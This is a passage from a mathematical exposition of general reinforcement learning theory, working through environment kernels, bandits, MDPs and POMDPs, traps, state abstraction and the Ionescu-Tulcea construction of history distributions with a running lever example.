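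The table's 16 entries, one for each two-cycle history of the lever, sum to 4 because each of the four action sequences has its own distribution over rewards. A joint distribution over actions and percepts would sum to 1, but it would also have to include how likely the agent is to choose each action, which the table leaves out. In general, the values for all histories of t cycles sum to |A|ᵗ, the number of action sequences.

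Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, trace the problem to the actions. In a joint distribution, the probability of the history so far would be split among the possible next actions. In the contextual form, each action is assigned the full probability, so the total grows by a factor of |A| in every cycle. They turn an environment into a joint distribution by giving each action the probability 1/|A|. In the lever example with two cycles, this multiplies every entry by 1/4, so the entries sum to 1, and the result describes an agent that chooses its action by coin flip in every cycle. Any other distribution over actions would also work, so an environment alone does not determine a unique joint distribution.

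Authors mark the special role of actions in different ways. Hutter writes actions and percepts in the order they occur and underlines only the percepts. Aslanides uses the ordinary vertical bar, but calls this an abuse of notation because there is no underlying joint distribution.

The double bar comes from information theory. *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (2013) credits it to Kramer, who used it for what he called causal conditioning. A typical application is a communication channel with feedback, where the sender can see each output before choosing the next symbol. The sender corresponds to the agent and the channel to the environment. *Directed Information* (2026) writes the joint distribution of everything sent and received as a product of two double-bar terms, one for the sender and one for the channel.

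Information theorists also convert between whole sequences and single steps. *Finite State Channels with Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback* states that the causally conditioned distribution and the sequence of one-step distributions correspond one to one. *To Feed or Not to Feed Back* (2010) adds that the whole-sequence form determines a one-step distribution only after histories with positive probability. This probability is taken under the joint distribution, so either the agent or the environment can make it 0. The contextual form does not depend on the agent's policy, so only the environment can leave a one-step distribution undetermined.

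Hutter's 2005 book calls environments "chronological conditional semimeasures", where "semimeasure" means that the probabilities may sum to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, kept the name but warned that these objects do not specify conditional probabilities. A conditional probability given the actions would be a joint probability divided by the probability of the actions, and an environment assigns no probability to actions. A year later, Leike replaced "conditional" with "contextual" because he found the old term confusing.

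Not everyone uses the new term. Wyeth and Hutter say "chronological semimeasure", and Ng and colleagues still describe the percepts as conditioned on the actions. Work that uses the older language can still treat actions correctly. The learning algorithm of Veness and colleagues encodes the record as a string of bits and predicts each bit of the next percept from the bits just before it. It updates its estimates after each percept bit, but only adds action bits to the context for the next prediction. It therefore learns how percepts follow actions without learning to predict the actions. The choice of word still matters when an agent's actions depend on earlier percepts, because conditioning on the actions can then give different probabilities from supplying them as inputs.

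### Drawing a machine at random

Hutter originally modelled the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange symbols. The environment is a machine q, which after t cycles has read the actions a₁…aₜ and written the percepts q(a₁…aₜ) = e₁…eₜ. It is chronological because it writes each percept before reading the next action, so eₜ cannot depend on later actions. Its earlier percepts are not a separate input because the earlier actions determine them. A deterministic agent and a deterministic environment machine together produce exactly one history.

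To allow for chance, Hutter replaces the single machine with a distribution μ(q) over machines. The probability that the environment answers the actions a₁…aₜ with the percepts e₁…eₜ is then the total probability of all machines that do so:

μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = sum of μ(q) over all q with q(a₁…aₜ) = e₁…eₜ

Hutter allows two interpretations of μ(q). The environment may really behave randomly, or it may be a deterministic machine, but the observer does not know which one. The two can also be combined, and the formula is the same in every case.

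For two cycles at the lever, a machine needs three entries, each 0 or 1: the reward for a first press, for a press after a press, and for a press after a wait. Waiting always gives 0. This makes 2³ = 8 machines, and we can draw one by choosing each entry independently with the lever's probabilities. Two of these machines return rewards 0, 1 for the actions p, p. They differ only in the entry for a press after a wait, which this run does not use. Their probabilities are 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018 and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, which sum to the 0.09 in the table.

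Other distributions over machines produce the same table. For example, we could choose the reward for a first press as before, but draw a single random number between 0 and 1 for the second cycle. A press after a press succeeds if the number is below 0.1, and a press after a wait succeeds if it is below 0.8. With this distribution, whenever a second press in a row succeeds, a press would also have succeeded had the agent waited first, whereas with independent entries it would have succeeded with probability 0.8. We cannot tell from any run which distribution is right, because the agent either pressed or waited in the first cycle and cannot go back to try the other action.

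A distribution over machines therefore determines what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion, which the kernel does not determine. But these machines take only actions as inputs, so they do not specify what follows an impossible history such as w1, whereas the kernel does.

Neither difference affects which actions are best in an actual run. Hutter states that an agent maximising expected reward over the machines takes the same actions as one using the corresponding probabilities. He prefers the machines for theoretical work, such as building a version of AIXI with limited computing time, and the probabilities for explicit calculations.

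Hutter mostly assumes that the agent runs for a finite number of cycles, and for the lever this assumption is necessary if each machine is an ordinary program. There are only countably many programs, so if their probabilities sum to 1, at least one program has some positive probability c. If the agent presses forever, this program produces one endless sequence of rewards, and the first t of these must have probability at least c, however large t is. But no sequence of t rewards from constant pressing has a probability above 0.9ᵗ, which eventually falls below c as t grows. An endless run can be described in this way if the machine has a second tape with an endless supply of random bits.

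## Bandits, Markov decision processes and partial observability as special cases

In the general theory, the next percept may depend on the entire history. Each standard model of reinforcement learning is a class of environments whose kernels depend on only part of that history.

### Three restrictions on the kernel

The simplest class is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each action plays one machine, and each machine pays out from its own fixed distribution. In Leike's definition, there is only one possible observation, and the percept depends only on the current action:

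ν(e | h, a) = ν(e | a) for every history h

The kernel doesn't depend on the history, but a learner still needs the history to estimate the payouts. It doesn't need the order of events, though. Hutter (2009) notes in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that a count of how often each outcome occurred is enough.

In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the percept may also depend on the last observation:

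ν(eₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ) = ν(eₜ | oₜ₋₁, aₜ)

A fixed symbol o₀ stands in for the missing observation in the first cycle. The observations of an MDP are called its states, so a bandit is an MDP with one state. Whether an environment is an MDP depends on what counts as an observation. Leike points out that most Atari 2600 games become MDPs if the last four frames form one observation. A single frame shows where a ball is, but not which way it is moving.

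A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has a hidden state. The environment starts in a state s₀. In each cycle, a transition kernel ν′(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) gives the distribution of the next state, and a percept kernel ν″(eₜ | sₜ) gives the distribution of the percept. The agent sees only the percept, so the contextual form adds up the probabilities of all paths through the hidden states:

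ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = sum over s₁…sₜ of ν′(s₁ | s₀, a₁) · ν″(e₁ | s₁) · … · ν′(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) · ν″(eₜ | sₜ)

(Leike's printed formula omits the sum, but the definition needs it whenever several paths are possible.)

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter test agents on small POMDPs of this kind. The agent moves around a grid of tiles and observes four bits, one for each side of its tile, with a 1 meaning there is a wall on that side. Tiles with the same surrounding walls look alike, so the agent has to work out its position from its earlier moves and percepts. Observations also don't distinguish an empty tile from one that dispenses rewards.

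### Where the lever belongs

The lever is neither a bandit nor an MDP. Its only observation is a blank, so if it were an MDP it would also be a bandit, and pressing would always have the same probability of success. But a press succeeds with probability 0.8 after w0 and 0.1 after p0, even though both histories end in the same percept.

The lever is, however, a POMDP with two or three states, depending on the definition. Two states suffice if the percept may depend on the previous state and the current action: the lever is ready if the last action was a wait, and unready otherwise, including at the start. In Leike's definition the percept depends only on the new state, so we need three states: one for a wait, which never earns a reward, one for a press on a ready lever and one for a press on an unready lever. The agent never observes the state, but it can always work it out from its own past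 actions.

Now suppose the observation reports whether the last action was a wait, with o₀ = "pressed". The lever then becomes an MDP.

| Last observation | Action | Next observation | Chance of reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| waited | p | pressed | 0.8 |
| pressed | p | pressed | 0.1 |
| either | w | waited | 0 |

An agent that presses after "waited" and waits after "pressed" earns 0.4 per cycle without any memory.

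### Histories as states

Aslanides and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that every environment has a hidden state of this kind. Leike gives a construction in which the states are the histories themselves. The environment starts in the empty history. After history h and action a, the transition kernel assigns probability ν(e | h, a) to the longer history hae, and the percept kernel returns the last percept of the new history with certainty. Only one path of states fits any given actions and percepts, so the sum over state paths has a single term, ν(e₁ | h₀, a₁) · … · ν(eₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ), which is the contextual form of the original environment.

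The agent's record also contains this state. An environment that returned the whole history as its observation would be an MDP. The Markov property alone therefore does not exclude any environment, and the restriction comes from assuming that there are few states or that states recur.

Treating each history as a state doesn't help an agent learn. Suppose an agent chooses its actions by coin flip for 1,000 cycles at the lever. With two states, it presses the ready lever about 250 times, and its observed success rate is within 0.05 of the true rate of 0.8 about 95% of the time. With histories as states, it never sees the same state twice. Each cycle is p0, p1 or w0, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories of ten cycles, and the agent passes through only one of them.

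Treating histories as states also makes guarantees for MDPs uninformative. Leike cites a bound by Auer and colleagues on regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. After t cycles, the regret is at most of order d · S · √(A · t), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The diameter d measures how many steps it takes on average to get from one state to another. With histories as states, S is infinite, and so is d, because the agent can never return to a shorter history.

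Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, describes the same obstacle in terms of equations. In a finite MDP, each state has an equation relating its expected future reward to those of the states that may follow, so there are as many equations as unknowns. With histories, each equation involves the expected future rewards of longer histories, so any finite set of equations has more unknowns than equations.

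### Recurrence and resets

Results about learning in MDPs and POMDPs usually assume that states recur. Leike defines two versions of this assumption. A process is ergodic if, for any two states and any policy, the expected time to get from the first to the second is finite. It is weakly communicating if, for any two states, at least one policy makes that time finite. (Many textbooks call the second property "communicating" and use "weakly communicating" for a looser property that also allows states the agent leaves for good.) The two-state lever is weakly communicating, because waiting makes it ready and pressing makes it unready. It isn't ergodic, because an agent that always presses never makes it ready.

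Many experiments also rely on resets. After losing an Atari game, the agent starts the same game again, so it has little reason to explore carefully, as Leike notes. Dong and colleagues don't assume that the environment resets, that the agent is told how long it will run, or that it can assess the best policy in a reasonable time.

The cloud phones of Beechey and colleagues fall in between. After each task, the system only returns the phone to its home screen, so changes to files may persist. The agent has to set up the next task and clean up afterwards, for example by deleting a file it created. In their first experiments, the researchers still fully reset the phones from time to time, because leftover changes could otherwise make a finite set of tasks trivial.

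### What a single trap costs

A trap is a part of the environment that the agent can enter but never leave. Suppose there is also a fragile lever. Pressing it succeeds with probability 0.1, the same as pressing the ordinary lever just after a press, but the first wait breaks it and every later reward is 0. The best policy for the fragile lever is to press forever, which earns an average of 0.1 per cycle, while the best policy for the ordinary lever is to alternate between pressing and waiting, which earns an average of 0.4.

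The two levers behave identically until the agent first waits, so an agent that doesn't know which lever it has can't find out by pressing. The probability q that it ever waits is therefore the same for both levers. With the fragile lever, the agent's long-run reward per cycle is 0.1 · (1 − q) on average, which is 0.1q less than the best policy's. With the ordinary lever, its average is at most 0.4q + 0.1 · (1 − q), which is at least 0.3 · (1 − q) less than the best policy's.

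| Probability of ever waiting | Loss with the fragile lever | Minimum loss with the ordinary lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3/4 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Whatever q is, the agent loses at least 0.075 per cycle with one of the two levers, and more time or computation doesn't reduce this. With a reset button, it could wait, press a few times, reset if no reward came, and lose almost nothing in the long run.

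Traps also affect how we judge an agent. Once the fragile lever has broken, every policy earns 0, so an agent that broke it does as well as possible from then on. The mistake adds to the agent's regret, but it doesn't affect a criterion based only on what is still achievable. Leike connects the two kinds of criterion by assuming that the environment is recoverable. This condition is similar to weak communication, but it applies to arbitrary environments and is defined without reference to states. Under this and some mild further assumptions, he proves that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of cycles, so its average regret per cycle shrinks to zero.

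Dong and colleagues state their guarantee for any environment, but it depends on a policy's reward averaging time, which a trap can make infinite. They define this time as the smallest τ such that, after every history and for every T, the policy's expected average reward over the next T cycles is within τ/T of its long-run average. For the policy that always presses the fragile lever, the long-run average is 0.1, but after any history that contains a wait, the average is 0. The gap stays at 0.1 however large T is, so no finite τ works. Their main bound requires this time to be finite for the best policy the agent can represent, which here is to press forever.

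### From histories back to states

In practice, agents rarely need the whole history. Hutter (2009) proposes feature reinforcement learning, in which the agent searches for a map φ from histories to a small set of states. He lists several summaries of the history that suffice, at least approximately.

| Environment | Sufficient summary |
|---|---|
| Chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy | the current board |
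| Classical physics | positions at two consecutive times |
| Clinical trials with unknown success rates | the count of each outcome |
| POMDP with known kernels | the probability of each hidden state, given the history |
| Any environment | the whole history |

For the lever, φ(h) only needs to record whether the last action was a wait.

Hutter's 2014 paper states exactly what such a map must preserve. For a history h and an action a, the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r is

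ν_φ(s′, r | h, a) = sum of ν(o, r | h, a) over all observations o with φ(h a o r) = s′

The map produces an MDP if this distribution is the same for all histories that φ assigns to the same state. The state must therefore predict both the next reward and the next state. For example, suppose a press succeeds with probability 0.8 after two waits in a row and 0.1 otherwise. A map that records only whether the lever is ready predicts the next reward correctly. But it merges histories that end in a press with those that end in a single wait, and one more wait makes the lever ready only after a single wait. A map that counts consecutive waits up to two separates these histories.

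If the condition holds, the agent can plan with the states alone. Hutter proves this for the expected sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor γ < 1 per cycle. Let δ be the largest gap, over all histories and actions, between the sum computed from states and the sum computed from histories. Each sum is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected sum from the next cycle on. The condition makes the expected next rewards equal and gives the next states the same probabilities, so every gap is at most γδ. Hence δ ≤ γδ, which is possible only if δ = 0. The argument works for any policy that treats merged histories alike, and for the best policy.

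### Finding a good map

The agent doesn't know the kernel, so it can't check this condition directly. Hutter instead chooses the map that allows the shortest description of the agent's experience in bits. The description covers the sequence of states given the actions, and the rewards given both. For n symbols of m possible kinds with relative frequencies θᵢ, the length is about

n · H + ½(m − 1) · log₂ n, where H = −(sum of θᵢ · log₂ θᵢ)

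The first term covers the symbols and the second covers their frequencies. A map that merges too much makes the rewards hard to predict, so they take more bits to encode, while one that distinguishes too much has more frequencies to record. We can apply this formula to 1,000 cycles of coin flips at the lever, assuming every outcome occurs exactly as often as expected.

| What the state records | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
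|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 505.4 | 505.4 |
| last action | 15.9 | 313.7 | 329.6 |
| last two actions | 83.6 | 325.6 | 409.2 |

The criterion correctly selects the last action here, but it is less certain that it is the right criterion in general. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), a short early version of the theory, listed this as a major open problem, and eight years later Leike wrote that the search for a good cost function had not succeeded. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) object that the bits for the states are unrelated to reward, and construct a simple environment in which the criterion gives unintuitive results. They drop these bits and add the length of the map's description, so that the simpler map is chosen in a tie. In the lever example, their criterion would still select the last action unless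 its map took almost 200 bits more to describe than the trivial one.

Searching all maps is impossible, so researchers restrict the candidates. Yang-Zhao and colleagues build states from logical statements about the history and test their agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) describes a class of maps that work as finite automata, in which the current state and the next observation determine the next state. For the lever, the update also needs the action because the observation is always blank.

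### Agent state and approximate summaries

Dong and colleagues build their agent around an update of this kind. Its agent state has three parts: a summary of the current situation, what the agent has learned, and internal data such as a clock. In the lever example, the first part could be the last action, and the second would contain, for each action in each situation, an estimated value and a count of how often the agent has tried it.

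The first part need not form an MDP. Dong and colleagues measure its quality by its distortion. An action's value is the best achievable discounted sum of rewards after taking it, and the distortion is the largest difference in any action's value between histories with the same summary. If the agent's summary of the lever records nothing, the distortion is 0.7, because a press succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.1, depending on the history, but leaves the lever unready either way, and waiting always has the same value. If the summary records the last action, the distortion is 0.

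If the averaging time is finite, their agent's long-run loss per cycle is at most four times the distortion. In some environments, every policy that relies only on the summary loses at least the distortion, so the bound can't be tightened by more than a factor of four. The bound doesn't include the number of states in the environment. At the lever with no summary, the bound is 2.8, which is uninformative because an agent can't lose more than 0.4. The best policy that ignores the history presses with probability 4/7 and earns about 0.23 per cycle, a loss of 0.17. With the last action as the summary, the bound is 0, so the agent eventually does as well as the best policy.

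Hutter's 2014 paper also covers maps from histories to states that don't produce an MDP. One can still construct an MDP on the same states, and its solution approximately solves the original problem if the state determines the original solution closely enough. This gives an upper bound on the number of states needed in any environment, because histories can be grouped by the value of each action, rounded to some precision. With two actions, values between 0 and 1 and steps of 0.01, there are at most 101² = 10,201 groups. But forming these groups requires the values that the agent wants to learn, and Hutter leaves open whether the result can lead to better algorithms.

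### Continual reinforcement learning

Continual reinforcement learning uses the same kernels on histories but does not assume that a good summary exists. *Position* argues that ergodicity, stationary dynamics and the ability to revisit states rarely hold once an agent is deployed. Modelling a problem as an MDP also suggests that learning ends when the agent has found the best policy. When the kernel is defined on histories, the environment can keep changing even though the kernel is fixed. After a history h, the kernel's values for all continuations of h form a new environment, which may differ from the original. For example, when the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the driver moves, which changes the matches available later.

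*Position* uses the definition by Abel and colleagues, under which a problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. The lever problem is not continual, because an agent can do as well as possible by alternating forever. Rojas and Lee use a related measure called plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations can influence its actions across a set of environments. An agent that alternates regardless of its percepts has zero plasticity.

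Now suppose that the lever occasionally switches, without notice, to a mode in which a press succeeds with probability 0.8 after a press and 0.1 after a wait. The agent should then press every time until the lever switches back, so it has to keep watching its rewards. A single policy on full histories can do this, and in the general theory that policy never changes. Whether the agent keeps learning depends on which policies it is choosing between. It never settles on one if its only options are "alternate" and "always press". But it has nothing left to learn if it can also choose a policy of using the rewards to detect and respond to each switch, and follows that policy from the start.

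## How a policy and an environment determine a distribution over histories

A policy gives probabilities for actions and an environment gives probabilities for percepts. A history contains both, so its probability depends on the two together. We can calculate it by starting with probability 1 for the empty history and following the interaction one symbol at a time. Each action contributes the probability that the policy gives it after the history so far. Each percept contributes the probability that the environment gives it after that history and the current action. Multiplying these factors over t cycles gives

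ν^π(hₜ) = product over k = 1, …, t of π(aₖ | hₖ₋₁) · ν(eₖ | hₖ₋₁, aₖ)

The function ν^π is the history distribution of the policy π in the environment ν. Leike's printed product runs to t, which is one cycle too many, since the history on the left has only t − 1 cycles. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment moves first, so the product has an extra factor for the initial percept.

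We can also collect the policy's factors and the environment's factors separately:

ν^π(hₜ) = π(a₁…aₜ ‖ e₁…eₜ₋₁) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The second part is the contextual form, which is therefore the environment's contribution to the probability of a history. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) isolates this contribution by treating a fixed sequence of actions as a policy that sends aₖ in cycle k whatever the percepts were, so that all the policy's factors are 1.

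The history distribution sums to 1 over all histories of t cycles, unlike the contextual form. With the earlier history and the last action fixed, the last environment factor sums to 1 over the possible percepts. The last policy factor then sums to 1 over the possible actions, which leaves the total for t − 1 cycles. Repeating this for each earlier cycle leaves the empty history, which has probability 1.

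### Two cycles at the lever

Suppose the agent at the lever flips a fair coin in every cycle to decide whether to press or wait. Of the 16 possible two-cycle histories, seven contain a reward for waiting and so have probability 0. The other nine are as follows.

| History | Factors | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| p0p0 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| p0p1 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.0225 | 1 |
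| p0w0 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.225 | 0 |
| p1p0 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.0225 | 1 |
| p1p1 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.0025 | 2 |
| p1w0 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.025 | 1 |
| w0p0 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| w0p1 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| w0w0 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The histories that begin with p0 have a total probability of 0.45, those that begin with p1 have 0.05, and those that begin with w0 have 0.5. These totals are the probabilities of the three one-cycle histories, and they sum to 1. The expected total reward is 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 2 × 0.0025 + 0.025 + 0.2 = 0.275.

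We can get the same figure by working backwards. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* derives two rules for the expected value of any quantity X that depends on the history:

E[X | h] = sum over a of π(a | h) · E[X | h, a]

E[X | h, a] = sum over e of ν(e | h, a) · E[X | hae]

The first rule averages over the agent's next action and the second over the environment's next percept. After w0, pressing earns 0.8 on average and waiting earns 0, so the expected second reward is 0.4. After p0 or p1, it is 0.05. These two cases each have probability 0.5, so the expected reward in the second cycle is 0.225. Adding the expected reward of 0.05 from the first cycle gives a total of 0.275.

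As with the contextual form, division recovers the factors, which now include the policy's probabilities. For example, the probability that the agent waits, receives 0 and then presses is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. Dividing this by the probability of w0 gives 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, the policy's probability of pressing after w0.

### From finite to infinite histories

We can't always tell from a fixed number of cycles whether the agent will ever receive a reward, or whether its average reward converges. To give such events a probability, we need a distribution over infinite histories.

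The construction starts by assigning probabilities to sets of infinite histories. For a finite history h, the cylinder set Cyl(h) contains all the infinite histories that begin with h. Its probability is ν^π(h), because an infinite run lies in this set exactly when its first cycles are h. Assigning a probability to each infinite history separately would not be enough. For the coin-flipping agent, every cycle contributes a factor of at most 0.5, so each infinite history has probability 0, and these zeros don't determine the probabilities of events.

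The same event can be written using cylinder sets of different lengths, so we have to check that the probabilities agree. At the lever, for example, the event "the first reward is 1" consists of Cyl(p1), which has probability 0.05, and Cyl(w1), which has probability 0. If we divide Cyl(p1) according to the second cycle, the parts have total probability 0.0225 + 0.0025 + 0.025 = 0.05, as before. In general, Cyl(h) splits into the sets Cyl(hae) for all actions a and percepts e. Their probabilities sum to ν^π(h) because the policy's action probabilities sum to 1, as do the environment's percept probabilities after each action. If the environment may stop producing percepts, its percept probabilities can sum to less than 1, so that case needs a modified construction.

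We now have a probability for every event that concerns only finitely many cycles. Other events are limits of these. For instance, "no reward ever" contains the infinite histories that belong to "no reward in the first t cycles" for every t. To find its probability for the coin-flipping agent, let uₜ be the probability that no reward has come in t cycles and the last action was a press, and let vₜ be the same for a wait. The lever starts as if the agent had just pressed, so u₀ = 1 and v₀ = 0. Each cycle then gives

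uₜ₊₁ = 0.45 · uₜ + 0.1 · vₜ and vₜ₊₁ = 0.5 · uₜ + 0.5 · vₜ

Solving these equations gives uₜ + vₜ = (14 · 0.7ᵗ − 5 · 0.25ᵗ) / 9. The probability of no reward is 0.7275 after two cycles, about 0.044 after ten and 0 in the limit. The agent therefore eventually receives a reward with probability 1, or "almost surely". The infinite history in which it waits forever is still possible but has probability 0. Which events are almost sure also depends on the policy, since an agent that always waits never receives a reward.

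The events form the smallest collection that contains all the cylinder sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. Such a collection is called a σ-algebra. A probability measure assigns a probability to each event, so that the set of all infinite sequences has probability 1 and the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. Leike notes that, under the usual axioms of set theory, some sets of infinite sequences lie outside the σ-algebra, so their probability is undefined.

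Carathéodory's extension theorem extends the probability measure from events about finitely many cycles to the whole σ-algebra. Its main condition concerns countable unions, but Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, uses a standard result to reduce it to a simpler one. The simpler condition is that the probabilities of events A₁, A₂, A₃, … tend to 0 whenever each event concerns finitely many cycles and contains the next, and no infinite history belongs to all of them.

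With finitely many actions and percepts, this condition holds automatically. Suppose none of the events is empty. There are finitely many possible first cycles, so at least one begins a history in every Aₙ. The same argument gives a second cycle that can follow it, then a third, and so on, which produces an infinite history. Each Aₙ concerns only finitely many cycles, and the infinite history agrees with some member of Aₙ on those cycles, so it belongs to Aₙ. Events with no common history must therefore become empty after finitely many steps, and their probability is then 0. This is why *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, which works with finite sets, can go directly from the sums over actions and percepts to Carathéodory's theorem.

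The extension is also unique. Two cylinder sets are either disjoint or one contains the other, so apart from the empty set, intersecting them produces nothing new. If two probability measures agree on all cylinder sets, the events on which they agree also include complements and countable disjoint unions. A standard result, the π-λ theorem, then shows that they agree on the entire σ-algebra. (The π in its name has nothing to do with policies.)

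### The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

The argument for finite sets fails when there are infinitely many percepts. If percepts can be any whole number, the events "the first percept is at least n" are never empty, yet no infinite history belongs to all of them. Their probabilities still tend to 0, since the environment gives a proper distribution over the first percept. But we need the probabilities to tend to 0 for every shrinking sequence of events with no history common to all of them, including sequences that involve more and more cycles.

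Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved in 1949 that a starting distribution and a sequence of kernels determine a unique probability measure on infinite sequences. Each symbol xₙ in a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … comes from its own measurable space Xₙ, meaning a set with a σ-algebra. The starting distribution is the distribution of x₁, and for each n a kernel gives the distribution of xₙ₊₁ after any x₁…xₙ. The measure is the only one that gives the first n symbols, for every n, the distribution obtained by applying the kernels in order.

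For an agent and its environment, the odd-numbered symbols are actions and the even-numbered ones are percepts. The policy supplies the kernels for the former and the environment those for the latter, so the sequence of kernels is

π(· | h₀), ν(· | h₀, a₁), π(· | h₁), ν(· | h₁, a₂), …

By the theorem, any policy π and environment ν with the same action and percept spaces together determine exactly one distribution over histories, ν^π. The spaces can be finite, countable or continuous.

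In continuous spaces, integrals replace the sums and products. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) gives the formula for a Markov process as one integral inside another, with one integral for each step. For a general policy and environment, the probability that the first action lies in a set B₁, the first percept in C₁, the second action in B₂ and the second percept in C₂ is

∫ over B₁ of π(da₁ | h₀) ∫ over C₁ of ν(de₁ | h₀, a₁) ∫ over B₂ of π(da₂ | h₁) ∫ over C₂ of ν(de₂ | h₁, a₂)

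Suppose the agent can press a lever with any force x between 0 and 1, and the press succeeds with probability x. If the agent chooses the force uniformly at random, each force has probability 0, and so does each history. But the probability that the agent uses a force above 1/2 and succeeds is the integral of x from 1/2 to 1, which is 3/8.

The same theorem underlies the theory of Markov decision processes. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses it to obtain a unique measure for each policy, given a distribution over initial states, and omits the proof as standard. In that setting, the policy and the transition kernel depend only on the current state, but the theorem also allows kernels that depend on the entire past.

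The theorem also covers search algorithms that try to optimise a function. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, describes an algorithm that repeatedly chooses a point and receives a noisy measurement of the function there. One kernel chooses the next point from the earlier results and another produces the measurement, just as a policy and an environment alternate. *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization* (2025) fixes the function and rewrites the algorithm's kernels so that they depend only on the earlier points. For each function, the theorem then gives a distribution over infinite sequences of points.

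### How the proof works

Suppose every event in the shrinking sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … has probability at least some fixed ε > 0. The proof constructs an infinite history that belongs to all of them. So if no history belongs to every event in a shrinking sequence, the probabilities of the events must tend to 0.

Let fₙ(a₁) be the probability of Aₙ given that the first action is a₁. Averaging fₙ over the policy's distribution for a₁ gives the probability of Aₙ, which is at least ε. Since the events shrink, fₙ(a₁) never increases with n, so it converges to a limit g(a₁). By the dominated convergence theorem, the average of g is also at least ε, so some action a₁ has g(a₁) ≥ ε. After this action, every Aₙ still has probability at least ε.

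The same step with the environment's kernel finds a percept e₁ after which every Aₙ still has probability at least ε. Alternating between the two kernels in this way produces an infinite history a₁e₁a₂e₂…

This history belongs to every Aₙ. Each Aₙ depends on only finitely many symbols. Once the history includes all of them, they determine whether Aₙ occurs, so the conditional probability of Aₙ is either 0 or 1. By construction it is at least ε, so it must be 1, and the history belongs to Aₙ.

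The proof does not assume a distance between percepts or a topology on the spaces. Kolmogorov's extension theorem starts from any consistent family of distributions over finitely many symbols, but it usually requires well-behaved spaces such as the real numbers. That requirement is unnecessary here because the kernels supply the extra structure. The kernels must be measurable, since otherwise the averages of fₙ might not exist.

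The construction can also start from any history h instead of the empty one, in which case the kernels determine a distribution over everything that follows h. This is useful because *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines conditional probabilities by division, which fails after histories with probability 0. In continuous spaces, every history may have probability 0. Marion proves that restarting the kernels from h gives a valid conditional distribution for the rest of the sequence.

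### Machine-checked proofs

Researchers have also checked the theorem with proof assistants, which are programs for writing and verifying formal proofs. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains why one can trust such a check in Isabelle/HOL. Users write the main steps of a proof and the program's tools fill in the details, but a small core has to accept every inference. A bug in the tools can therefore cause an error message, but not an invalid proof.

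Johannes Hölzl formalised the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in Isabelle/HOL in 2017, for sequences whose symbols all come from the same space. One can apply his version to an agent and its environment by treating each cycle as a single symbol (a, e) from A × E, with the kernel π(a | h) · ν(e | h, a). Marion's version, written in the proof assistant Lean, allows a different space at each position, so actions and percepts can alternate as separate symbols. It is now part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics.

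Marion relied on Mathlib's theory of kernels. Degenne, who developed most of it, describes an operation that joins two kernels when the second can depend on both the input and the output of the first. Applying this operation to the policy's kernel and the environment's gives a kernel for one cycle, and repeating it gives the product formula.

This repetition was one of the main obstacles. On paper, it makes no difference whether we group three symbols as (x, y) followed by z or as x followed by (y, z). Lean treats these as different types of object, so kernels that can be combined on paper may not combine in Lean. Marion avoided the problem by having each kernel return the whole sequence so far, including its input. A kernel that extends sequences from length a to length b can then be combined directly with one that extends them from b to c.

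If the construction starts from a history h, the resulting infinite history should begin with h almost surely. Marion couldn't prove this in Lean for arbitrary spaces, because in some of them the set of histories that do not begin with h is not an event and so has no probability. He instead proved a weaker fact about pairs of histories, which was enough for the result on conditional distributions.

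*TorchLean* (2026) uses Mathlib's kernels to define Markov decision processes with general measurable states and actions. Its kernel takes only the current state and action, whereas a general environment takes the whole history. These proofs confirm that the theory for finite sets extends to continuous observations and actions without hidden conditions on the spaces. They don't affect the finite case, where the simpler argument was already sufficient.

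### Environments that a policy cannot tell apart

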